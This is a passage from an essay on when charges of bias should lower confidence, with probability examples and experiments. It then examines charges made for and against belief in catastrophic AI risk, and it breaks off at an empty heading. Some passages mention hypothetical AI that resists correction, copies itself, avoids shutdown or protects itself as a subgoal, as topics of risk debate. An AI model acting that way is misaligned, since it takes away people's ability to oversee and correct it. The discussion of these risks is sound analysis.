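Someone's impression that she is objective and her opponent is biased is therefore weak evidence, because she would probably have it whether or not it was true. Ballantyne compares her to a pilot who may have hypoxia and needs an oxygen detector to find out. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues studied hypoxia by sitting in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. In one test, two men planned to stay in for an hour, but people outside noticed that they had turned blue and could hardly stand, and let the air back in. The men wrote in their notes that they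 were indignant at the interruption. The people outside could judge the men's condition better because they had enough oxygen, but people who watch a political argument usually have political opinions of their own.

Ballantyne doubts that techniques for removing bias will often help. Imagining the opposite result worked well for the people who read research on the death penalty, but he cites a warning that people who argue against their own view can end up more convinced of it. He concludes that we often cannot justify discounting our opponents as biased, and that we should therefore hold many controversial beliefs less confidently. The second conclusion follows more directly for conciliatory philosophers than for steadfast ones, who think a person may have other grounds for staying confident.

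### When both sides make the charge

We can work out how much a charge of bias should matter by treating each person's opinion as evidence, like a fuel gauge reading. Suppose Maya and Tom consider a yes-or-no question. The two answers are equally likely at the start, and Maya and Tom each get such questions right 80% of the time. Maya thinks the answer is yes, so her odds for yes are 4 to 1. Tom then says no. He would say this 20% of the time if the answer were yes and 80% if it were no, so his opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Maya's odds return to 1 to 1, and she should be 50% confident that the answer is yes.

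Suppose Maya has independent evidence of a 50% chance that Tom would have said no whatever the truth was. If the answer is yes, the probability that he says no is 100% if he is biased and 20% if he is not, which averages 60%. If the answer is no, the probabilities are 100% and 80%, which average 90%. The likelihood ratio of his answer is 60/90, or 2/3. Maya's odds are 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67 to 1, so she should be about 73% confident.

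If she were certain that Tom was biased in this way, his answer would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and she could go back to 80%. At most, the charge can prevent Tom's opinion from counting against hers. It gives her no new evidence that the answer is yes.

Suppose Tom then shows that Maya also had a 50% chance of saying yes whatever the truth was. By the same calculation, her answer has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5. Multiplying this by 2/3 gives 1, so she should be 50% confident again. Both opinions are now weaker evidence. Even without Tom's opinion, Maya's answer would support only 60% confidence.

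These figures assume that Maya and Tom reached their answers independently, and that neither is more likely to be biased if the answer is yes than if it is no. They also assume that 50% was the chance of bias before Maya heard Tom's answer. Hearing him say no should make her more suspicious, just as a reading of Full made the driver more suspicious of her gauge, and the calculation already allows for this. If 50% is instead her estimate after hearing his answer but setting aside her own opinion, she should be about 68% confident.

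A steadfast philosopher may object to treating Maya's opinion as a reading. Maya also has the reasons that led her to it, and this time they may be much better than her average record suggests. If she is allowed to rely on them directly, she doesn't have to lower her confidence to 50% when Tom disagrees, and she has less need to show that he is biased.

### Which explanations people find damaging

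Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*, found that most of the people they tested did not treat every scientific explanation of a belief as counting against it. They mention a newspaper headline that suggests any such explanation does, which says a woman thinks she believes in God, when "in fact, it's just a chemical reaction" in her brain.

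In the first experiment, 173 American adults read about a man named Michael whose brain is scanned while he expresses a belief, such as that there is a God or that germs cause some diseases. Michael later reads that activity in the active brain region usually accompanies true beliefs, false beliefs, or simply beliefs about that subject. Participants rated how his confidence should change, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.36 when the activity usually accompanied true beliefs and −0.40 when it usually accompanied false ones. When Michael learned only that the region was active during beliefs about that subject, the average was 0.83, so participants tended to think that even this should make him more confident.

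That last result is odd, since the existence of a brain region for religious beliefs is hardly evidence that there is a God. Plunkett and colleagues suspected that people took the information as a sign that Michael's brain was working properly. In a second experiment, 107 people read that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true. They still thought Michael should become more confident if the region was working normally (an average of 0.75), but not if it was working abnormally (−0.06, not significantly different from zero). Given what they had read, neither fact should have changed his confidence.

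A third experiment, with 258 people, added explanations from genetics, cognitive psychology and childhood development. One was that people are more likely to hold the belief if they had an attachment disorder as children, which resembles what people say about each other in quarrels. The average was 0.34 for normal causes and −0.17 for abnormal ones, though the second figure was again not significantly different from zero. Participants also expected to become more confident in their own belief when an abnormal cause explained the opposing belief than when a normal cause did, even though they had learned nothing to show that the opposing belief was false.

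The fourth experiment separated two senses of "normal", common and working properly. In it, 196 people read that belief in God accompanies a certain pattern of brain activity. Whether the pattern was common or rare made no difference. But they thought Michael should become more confident if the pattern came from a brain system doing what it evolved to do (0.39), and less confident if it came from a defect (−0.45). Street and Joyce draw nearly the opposite lesson from evolution, because a system can do what it evolved to do without producing true beliefs.

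In the last experiment, 539 people judged an imaginary discovery about what causes either belief in God or atheism. They said, for example, whether schools should teach it and whether other scientists should repeat the research before anyone accepted it. Atheists were more skeptical of the discovery when it traced atheism to abnormal rather than normal brain activity, and when it traced belief in God to normal rather than abnormal activity. Theists showed no significant difference of this kind.

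All the participants were Americans recruited through one website. In two of the experiments, the researchers excluded about half the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but including those who failed the checks did not change the main results. The experiments did not test explanations that appeal to wishful thinking, as Freud's does, and they measured what people said should happen to a belief rather than actual changes in belief. Still, the results suggest that a charge of bias may persuade people more than it should if it makes the opponent sound ill or damaged.

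### When a charge breaks the symmetry

Suppose two equally experienced surveyors inspect a house. The first says the foundations are sound and the second says they are sinking. The buyer then learns that the first surveyor will receive a bonus if the sale goes through, while the second receives the same fee either way. She now has a good reason to give the first surveyor's opinion less weight. She can learn about the bonus without having any view about the foundations, and it would tempt him to call them sound whether or not they were. If he had said they were sinking, the bonus would have been no reason to discount his opinion.

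She should also find out whether anything offsets the bonus, such as having to pay for the repairs if he is wrong. His record would be the best evidence, because it could show how much the bonus affects him. If his reports were usually right when no bonus was at stake, but when one was, many of the houses he called sound later sank, she has good reason to discount this report.

She has to investigate the other surveyor just as carefully, since he may have a brother who repairs foundations. The two surveyors need not be equally unbiased. If Maya had a 20% chance of saying yes regardless of the truth, and Tom had a 50% chance of saying no regardless of the truth, she should still be about 61% confident in her answer. But she should estimate both chances from the same kind of evidence, such as their past predictions or the opinion of someone with no stake in the answer. If she judges Tom by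 his interests and herself by how fair she feels, her estimates will probably favor her even if she is the more biased of the two.

The charge also has to apply to enough of the people who disagree. If five other surveyors, working independently for a fixed fee, also say the foundations are sound, the first surveyor's bonus hardly matters. And if the buyer can have someone expose the foundations, she can find out whether they are sinking without deciding whom to trust.

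Putnam's charge against Nozick does not seem to meet these conditions. He apparently used Nozick's political views, the subject of their disagreement, to infer that Nozick lacked a certain sensitivity, and Nozick could make the same inference about him. Putnam would have had a better case if he had found, for example, that Nozick often misjudged how much people were suffering in situations unrelated to politics. Without such evidence, the conciliatory view implies that both men should have become less confident. On the steadfast view, Putnam might still have been entitled to his opinion, but because of his arguments about politics rather than his diagnosis of Nozick.

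## Charges against belief in catastrophic AI risk

People who believe in catastrophic AI risk think there is a serious chance that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower a large part of humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two ways this could happen. People might misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons, or AI systems more capable than any human might resist correction while pursuing goals that conflict with human interests.

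Critics have traced belief in catastrophic AI risk to business interests, religion, childhood trauma and an all-embracing worldview. Doing this before showing that the belief is mistaken is what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism. But hardly anyone outside the AI companies can examine their unreleased systems, so most people have to rely on what others say about them, and a speaker's motives are relevant to whether to trust those claims.

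### Interest

*The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch by the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng, lists incentives to make people afraid of AI. Large companies can use the fear to get governments to burden their competitors with rules. Entrepreneurs can attract investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightening people is also cheap publicity, and new rules bring customers to businesses that help other companies comply. Ng has seen people start with mild warnings, receive praise and become more alarmist. He thinks some of them then keep going because they want to stay consistent.

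An executive might therefore exaggerate the danger on purpose, or come to believe in it through motivated reasoning. But Ng's list shows only that some people would gain from the belief, not how many believers hold it for that reason. Ng himself says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. He also declares his own commitment to open-source AI, which he worries regulation could stifle.

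David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, made a more specific charge in late 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block the training or release of a model. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Sacks argued that the costs are fixed, so only large companies can absorb them.

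Sacks may be right about who would gain from AI rules. Restaurant ventilation rules may favor large chains, but that doesn't affect whether smoke is harmful. His point is a reason to look carefully at how AI rules treat small developers, but it isn't decisive even there, because safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and alter.

The charge matters more to someone relying on Amodei's word. Suppose a listener is 10% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe, and thinks an executive would be twice as likely to warn of a catastrophe if one were coming as if one were not. Amodei's warning should then raise her confidence to about 18%. If she learns that he would have given it whether or not a catastrophe was coming, to hold back competitors, she should return to 10%. She has no reason to go lower, or to change her mind if she never relied on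 his word.

It is hard to tell how far self-interest explains Amodei's warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to favor rules that slow everyone down. But AI executives' warnings do not seem to have won them much favor with the government. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that Washington increasingly regards them as a political liability.

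Sacrifices are better evidence of sincere belief than words. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies in September to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. Anthropic has since pushed back its releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks, without waiting for a law. A company that was only pretending to be worried would be less likely to do this. Still, six weeks is a short delay, and a company that is about to sell shares may want to look responsible. Even if Anthropic's leaders are sincere, they could be wrong about the risk.

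Many people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe have no AI company to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and others without the executives' interests signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Sigal Samuel interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. They want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence (AI smarter than all of humanity), which would not serve Anthropic's interests. Sacks's charge does not apply to any of these people, though Ng's point about attention could, since warnings bring them readers and invitations.

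Employees of AI companies may benefit when people think their work is powerful, but a slowdown in AI development could cost them money. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow development if necessary. According to VandeHei and Allen, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models entirely, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

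The charge of interest is therefore a good reason to ask for outside confirmation of what companies say about their own systems. It gives little reason for someone to be less confident if they rely on testimony from other sources or on arguments that anyone can examine.

### Religion

An essay from the Social Science Research Council says that fear of AI expresses "repressed ancient anxieties" and that the predicted catastrophe is no different from apocalypses predicted in the past. It concludes that the warnings should matter less to policymakers. Critics who compare the belief to religion may mean that it resembles religious belief or descends from it, or that people who predict the end of the world have a poor record.

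Belief in catastrophic AI risk does resemble religious belief about the end times. Many people who hold it expect an end that few others see coming, and some think paradise is possible if humanity avoids it. According to an article from Religion News Service, thinking about the end times also reassures some Christians, because they are on the side of a God powerful enough to bring them about. The article draws on Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who argue that extinction scenarios make AI seem "godlike". This might explain why someone would want to build and control such an AI, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because they want nobody to build one.

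A correct warning about a danger to all of humanity would share many features with an apocalyptic prophecy, so finding those features in warnings about AI is almost no evidence against them. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the earth, they would also announce that the end was coming, and few people could follow their calculations.

To show that belief in catastrophic AI risk descends from religion, a critic would need historical evidence that believers took the idea from religion or that a religious upbringing made it convincing to them. Similar fears can have separate causes. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how, right after the First World War, thinkers across the West suddenly began to worry that war with ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilization. It traces this fear to the war itself, in which machine guns had killed men by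 the hundred, and to the shock felt by people who had thought humanity was progressing beyond such things.

The fear of AI also has its own history. Swoboda and colleagues trace one of its main ideas to a 1965 work by I. J. Good, who suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could do so repeatedly. Yudkowsky originally wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence, but changed his mind when he came to think that nobody knew how to control it. Even if religion had inspired either of them, it might have mattered no more than the dream that Kekulé said gave him the structure of benzene. It would matter if a religious upbringing also made weak arguments look strong. A believer in AI risk who grew up expecting the Last Judgment could check this by asking whether people without that background find the arguments equally convincing.

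Another kind of evidence is how often such warnings have come true. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, recalls older relatives saying that people once expected the air to become unbreathable by the 1970s. People later feared overpopulation, the year 2000 computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. If we knew only that a prediction foretold the end of the world, we should give it very little credence.

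But we usually know more about a prediction of disaster than that earlier ones failed. A prediction based on a calendar includes no explanation of how the disaster would happen, so its failure is weak evidence against predictions that do include one. Some predictions also fail because people act on the warning, as programmers did when they fixed the Y2K bug before 2000. And the record of human extinction predictions can only contain failures, because nobody would be left to record a success.

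The record of similar failed warnings should mainly affect the probability a person starts from. Someone who starts at one in a thousand because of that record can still reach 20%, but only with evidence that is about 250 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Believers who never considered the record should become less confident, but those who started low because of it have already accounted for it.

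Past predictions about AI are a more relevant record than past predictions about the end of the world. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022. According to a summary of the report, experts and superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate forecasting) did about equally well by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated AI progress. So the experts do not seem to have exaggerated how fast AI would improve, though they could still be exaggerating how dangerous it will be.

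### Early trauma

Valentine, a member since 2011 of the community around LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, suggests an emotional cause for belief in catastrophe. An infant left uncomforted may feel pain before it has any idea of people or objects, so the pain colors how the whole world looks. As an adult, this person can express the pain only by describing the world as horrifying. Other people's agreement feels a little like being heard but brings no comfort, so the descriptions become more horrifying. Valentine thinks the danger from AI is probably real but that this process leads people to exaggerate it.

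The evidence is mostly impressions, such as how often conversations at the community's parties in the 2010s turned to infinite torture. Valentine is not sure the explanation is right, and admits that it might be hard to disprove conclusively if it is wrong. People do not remember their infancy, so asking believers about it would not help much.

One commenter claimed to be more traumatized than most people on the forum but to expect dangerous AI much later than they do. Valentine counted this as slight evidence against the idea, but replied that most trauma does not lead people to fear AI, just as most trauma does not make people alcoholics. Another commenter offered a rival explanation, that the end of the world is a good excuse for ignoring overdue bills and dirty dishes. Either explanation could account for a community that talks a great deal about doom, but so could its members having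 noticed a real danger.

Valentine therefore proposed that people should stop and reconsider their focus on doom if January 2028 felt "basically like it does today". *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, describes AI becoming extremely dangerous within a few years. Oliver Habryka replied that most people he knows who expect powerful AI fairly soon think it most likely between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not count much against their view. An *AI 2027* co-author said he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, but now gave a 50% chance of it happening by the end of 2028.

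Another reply was that a delay would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but little about how dangerous it will be. Valentine accepted that choosing a date was harder than it had seemed, but still wanted to know what observation would distinguish a real danger from distress.

One commenter thought people could look for such evidence immediately. The commenter argued that predicting when AI will arrive stirs emotions more than it helps reduce the danger, and that the reverse is true of studying the inner workings of AI models. If distress drives the community, its members should therefore spend too much time on predictions. The commenter's impression was that most of them do, although a separate group does not. This is a better test than waiting for 2028, but the result rests on one person's impression, and people also have practical reasons to care about dates, such as deciding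 whether to save for retirement.

No one is likely to carry out the original check now, because AI progress since mid-2025 has already made the situation feel very different. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one measure of that progress, the length of software tasks, in human expert time, that AI can complete with 80% success. It was 1.5 hours in April 2026 and just over three hours by May 8, close to what the median expert had forecast for the end of the year. In November, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

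These results do not refute Valentine, who expected the situation to look worse every year whether the danger was growing or distress was distorting people's view of it. But childhood distress does not affect benchmark scores, so measured progress is good evidence that believers are not simply imagining that AI is becoming more powerful. Fear could still distort people's judgments about how much of that power is dangerous.

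If Valentine is right about some believers, they are like the nervous passenger who hears strange noises from the engine. They should give less weight to anything that seemed convincing only because they were afraid. They can keep any confidence supported by evidence that calm people also find convincing, which for some believers may be most of it.

### Worldview

Samuel compares the debate about AI to the drawing that can look like either a rabbit or a duck. One view is that AI is a normal technology like electricity, and society will adapt to it. The other is that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky has put the odds of this at 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel his were above 95%. Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to compare an argument with a counterargument, but she found it hard to take both views seriously at once. She concluded that they are worldviews,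 in which assumptions, values and ways of interpreting evidence support one another, so a faulty part is hard to notice.

Samuel claims that people's confidence comes mostly from these background assumptions, not from the arguments they give. Her evidence is largely her own experience of reading both sides. The forum post *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects instead that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and vague theoretical arguments rather than evidence. If that is true, their case is weak regardless of what caused their belief.

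*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, provides better evidence about worldviews. Eleven experts who were concerned about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

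Even this small change was not all due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they stayed so far apart. Their expectations about the next few years do not explain it either. One of the best questions in the study was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

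Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being.

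Rosenberg and colleagues found that these differences reflected different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. This supports Samuel's diagnosis, although the study was small and its organizers chose people who disagreed strongly. The concerned participants may also not be typical of AI experts, because staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other members of the effective altruism movement recommended them.

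However, a worldview can be a relevant influence on belief. The extinction of large mammals and the slowness of most historical change are both evidence, and people can argue about which is the better guide to AI. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on a podcast, sorts the two sides' views into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. If people can break a worldview into premises like these, its holders are making arguments that critics can test one premise at a time.

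The charge would undermine the belief if something unrelated to the truth had led people to their worldview. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possibility. They also found that each group would learn a lot from hearing that its peers had changed their minds. This could reflect conformity, but they think it more likely that people expect their peers to change their minds only in response to new information.

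Since the skeptics have a worldview too, the charge gives no reason to prefer their figure. If both groups should move toward each other's figure, it is not obvious how far. The midpoint between 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but if one group divides its odds and the other multiplies its odds by the same factor until they match, both end up at about 1.7%. A figure like Yudkowsky's is more vulnerable than either group's. If an argument has five steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole argument is only 59% likely to be sound. Anyone near certainty needs much stronger steps, or several separate arguments for the same conclusion.

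Later surveys suggest that evidence can move people who start from different assumptions. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity counts as 8 and the rise of humans as 10. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which narrowed the gap between the groups. A large impact could still be a good one, and about 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. The survey does not show that the disagreement in the 2023 study has narrowed, because the groups were different and the question was not about catastrophe.

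### Distraction from present harms

Critics also say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. This objection is to the belief's effects, like Geuss's criticism of a belief system's function. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who calls the talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, also accuses them of self-interest, and that charge needs its own evidence.

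Swoboda and colleagues set out the complaint as an argument that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. They found little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply, and may explain much of the worry too. Technology executives were influential before anyone discussed extinction, and executives in industries such as tobacco usually played down the risks of their products. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

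Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported, though they accept that the two concerns may sometimes compete for resources. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but readers can check the investment figures and the California bills without relying on him.

Even if the complaint were correct, it would not make a catastrophe less likely. A town that spends its whole budget on flood defenses may neglect its roads, and residents may have good reason to object, but the state of the roads is not evidence of how high the river will rise.

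## Charges against skepticism about catastrophic AI risk

People who fear an AI catastrophe say that others doubt the risk because they make money from AI, cannot bear to think about the danger, go along with their colleagues, cannot picture the catastrophe, or dislike the people who warn about it. As with the charges against believers, we can ask what evidence there is that the supposed cause influenced a doubter's view, and how much it should affect the doubter's confidence.

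### Capability and danger

Someone may doubt that AI will become extremely capable, or that extremely capable AI would be catastrophic. Suppose Rosa thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will far surpass humans by 2050, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Sam thinks the chances are 80% and 2.5%. Both therefore put the chance of such a catastrophe at 2%. If both become certain that AI will far surpass humans by then, Rosa should raise her estimate to 20%, but Sam should raise his only to 2.5%. Learning that bias makes people underestimate AI's abilities could therefore change Rosa's estimate a great deal, but Sam's hardly at all.

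Both doubts are common among experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly published machine learning researchers, and 111 took part. Of these, 42% agreed that AI better at research than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". AI's progress since then is a strong reason to reconsider how far away such AI is, but it is weaker evidence about whether people could turn it off.

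### Denial

Louis Rosenberg runs the company Unanimous AI (he is not the Rosenberg of the 2023 study of disagreement about AI risk). In *The rise of AI denialism* (Big Think, late 2025), he asked why so many people were saying that AI progress had stalled and that AI output was "slop". He answered that society was entering denial, the first stage of grief, because humans may soon "lose cognitive supremacy" to machines. In another version of the essay, *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* (VentureBeat), he called talk of an AI bubble a "societal defense mechanism".

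Rosenberg had good evidence that AI was improving. In a survey from around the start of 2020, computer scientists gave a 75% chance that AI could write simple programs by 2033. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 got a perfect score on the problems from the world finals of a university programming contest. This evidence shows that the doubters were wrong about progress, but not that grief caused their mistake. Rosenberg himself mentions a simpler explanation, that GPT-5 had disappointed many casual users. He would have had a better case if, for example, the people most upset by the idea of smarter machines were also the most likely to say that progress had stalled.

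Although he has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade, his charge also concerns AI's capability rather than its danger. Someone could accept everything he says about AI's progress and still think that people will easily control it. Mounk's charge in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* is also about capability, and his examples of denialism include articles that dismiss AI as incompetent.

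The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies, thinks the word "denialism" is a way to dismiss critics as frightened, ill-informed or wishful. Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, complains that Rosenberg argues with unnamed "pundits" and "influencers" and misdescribes the dispute. She wants to discuss the harms companies do in building and selling AI systems, such as devaluing people's work, and does not accept that the technology is inevitable. A contest result doesn't address those objections, though it is a proper answer to critics who claim that AI cannot do difficult intellectual work.

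Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* points out that Rosenberg conflates denialism with denial. Denialism is the rejection of established facts despite overwhelming evidence, while denial is a way of coping with something upsetting. We can show that someone is a denialist by producing the facts, but we need evidence about their state of mind to show that they are in denial.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a charge that comes closer to addressing doubt about danger. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, except that this time the shapes are real creatures. He says many people "desperately want to believe" that the creatures are only a pile of clothes on a chair.

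Some people surely avoid frightening thoughts, but it is hard to tell who does. A scientist who gets annoyed when a journalist asks about extinction may be afraid, or may just be tired of a question that seems silly. If both sorts of scientist are equally likely to get annoyed, the annoyance is no evidence of denial. As Valentine suggested, fear could just as easily explain belief in catastrophe, so it is not enough to show that a doubter is afraid.

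Doubters who suspect themselves of denial can ask whether they would accept the same reassurance on another subject. If engineers said they would deal with any cracks in a new bridge as they appeared, a doubter might want to know how bad the first crack could be. Doubters who find they have been too easily reassured about AI should give that reassurance less weight.

### Threats to human identity

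Rosenberg's explanation has some support from psychology. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) summarizes ten studies of people who see relations between humans and AI as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. This belief made people more averse to AI because it made AI seem a greater threat to human identity. They defended themselves by denying that AI was competent and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI was superior to people and on tasks that humans and AI share, but weaker on dangerous tasks.

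Wang's abstract for a conference poster doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, so it is hard to say how much this matters. The studies also measured aversion to AI, not beliefs about catastrophe. Denying that AI is competent could lead someone like Rosa to dismiss the risk, but people who feel threatened by AI might also be quicker to believe that it will kill them. Until someone measures both effects, Wang's results give no reason to think that threats to identity make people doubt that AI is dangerous.

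### Pay and career

A manager at an AI company may hope its product will make her rich, and the company may forbid her to call the product dangerous in public. Her hopes could bias her beliefs, but the rule affects only what she says. The rule therefore gives a journalist reason to ignore her assurances, but it gives the manager no reason to doubt her own belief.

Field's survey provides a little evidence about how views differ by job. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.57 among people in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers. The difference between industry and academia is small, and only about a sixth of participants worked in industry. Safety researchers differ much more from both groups, but their careers also depend on the answer. People also choose jobs that fit what they already believe, so these averages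 do not show that anyone's pay changed their mind.

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues argue that incentives mislead AI's critics as well as its promoters. Executives benefit when people believe their forecasts, but writers, artists and professors also have a motive to accept weak arguments against AI, because it threatens their income and status. Kumar and colleagues add that this motive does not refute the arguments, and that these critics are also experts on the institutions AI may be damaging. They therefore address the arguments directly. In response to the complaint that chatbots harm the climate, for example, they estimate that a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes.

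The critics Kumar and colleagues have in mind say that AI is unreliable, bad for the environment or built on stolen work. A motive to condemn AI might lead people to underrate its abilities, but it would hardly make them doubt that AI could kill everyone, since that would be the best possible reason to condemn it. Kumar and colleagues themselves list human extinction among the worries that deserve to be taken more seriously.

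### Colleagues, pictures and messengers

Social pressure can also keep people from voicing their worries. Suppose ten researchers speak at a conference and five are worried about catastrophe, but four of those five don't mention it for fear of looking foolish. The audience hears one warning and may take the silence of the other nine as a sign there is nothing to worry about. A listener who learns about the pressure should give that silence less weight.

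In Field's survey, 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey collected no personal information, so participants had less reason to hide their worries. But only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and those who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond. AI's defenders also face pressure. Kumar and colleagues say that in some circles criticizing AI shows solidarity, and anyone who disagrees can expect a "pile-on".

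Another explanation is that people doubt the danger because they cannot picture it. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he found the arguments for AI risk fairly strong, but that the danger did not feel real to him. He could imagine burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, but when he asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing people, the answer was "whirling knives". He used to think his lack of fear was an important sign that the arguments were wrong. He now gives it less weight because feelings often lag behind what people already know. Many soldiers, for example, go to war knowing that the trenches will be terrible and are still shocked by them.

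If people doubt the danger because they lack a vivid picture of it, giving them one should make them more worried. Field asked each participant to read one of four short texts. One was a dramatic scenario set in the near future, and another was a news article that did not mention catastrophe. None of the texts changed people's beliefs significantly. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

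A doubter who asks for a concrete scenario, such as how an AI would get control of factories or weapons, may also be asking for evidence. The doubter wants to know which steps would have to succeed, and a vague answer is a reason to suspect that nobody has worked them out. A vivid scenario proves little by itself, and the clear picture of killer robots that many people have from films can make the real arguments sound silly.

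Finally, some people may reject the warnings because they find the people giving them hysterical or arrogant. A speaker's manner does not affect whether the arguments are sound, so these doubters can look for the arguments in the work of someone they respect. Field's participants rated an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, as the most convincing of four texts, though the differences were not statistically significant.

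### Not knowing the arguments

Field's main finding concerns the experts' familiarity with AI safety research. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts statistically for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also asked about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Fifteen percent of those who knew this subject well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

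Field suggests that some experts are skeptical because they do not know the research, rather than because they disagree with it. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. People who know astrologers' vocabulary are probably more likely to believe in astrology, which is no evidence that astrology works. Much of the survey's correlation between familiarity and concern may come from the safety researchers, who knew the terms and mostly rejected the claim that the risk is overstated. There were at most about ten of them, mostly from the fellowship program that funded the survey. They also knew less than other participants about some technical parts of machine learning, so doubters could accuse them of ignorance too.

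A charge of ignorance is easier to deal with than one about motives. If an expert formed an opinion without having heard of instrumental convergence, that is a reason to be less confident in the opinion. But the expert can read about the idea and judge whether it is any good, after which their earlier ignorance no longer matters.

### Expecting to worry later

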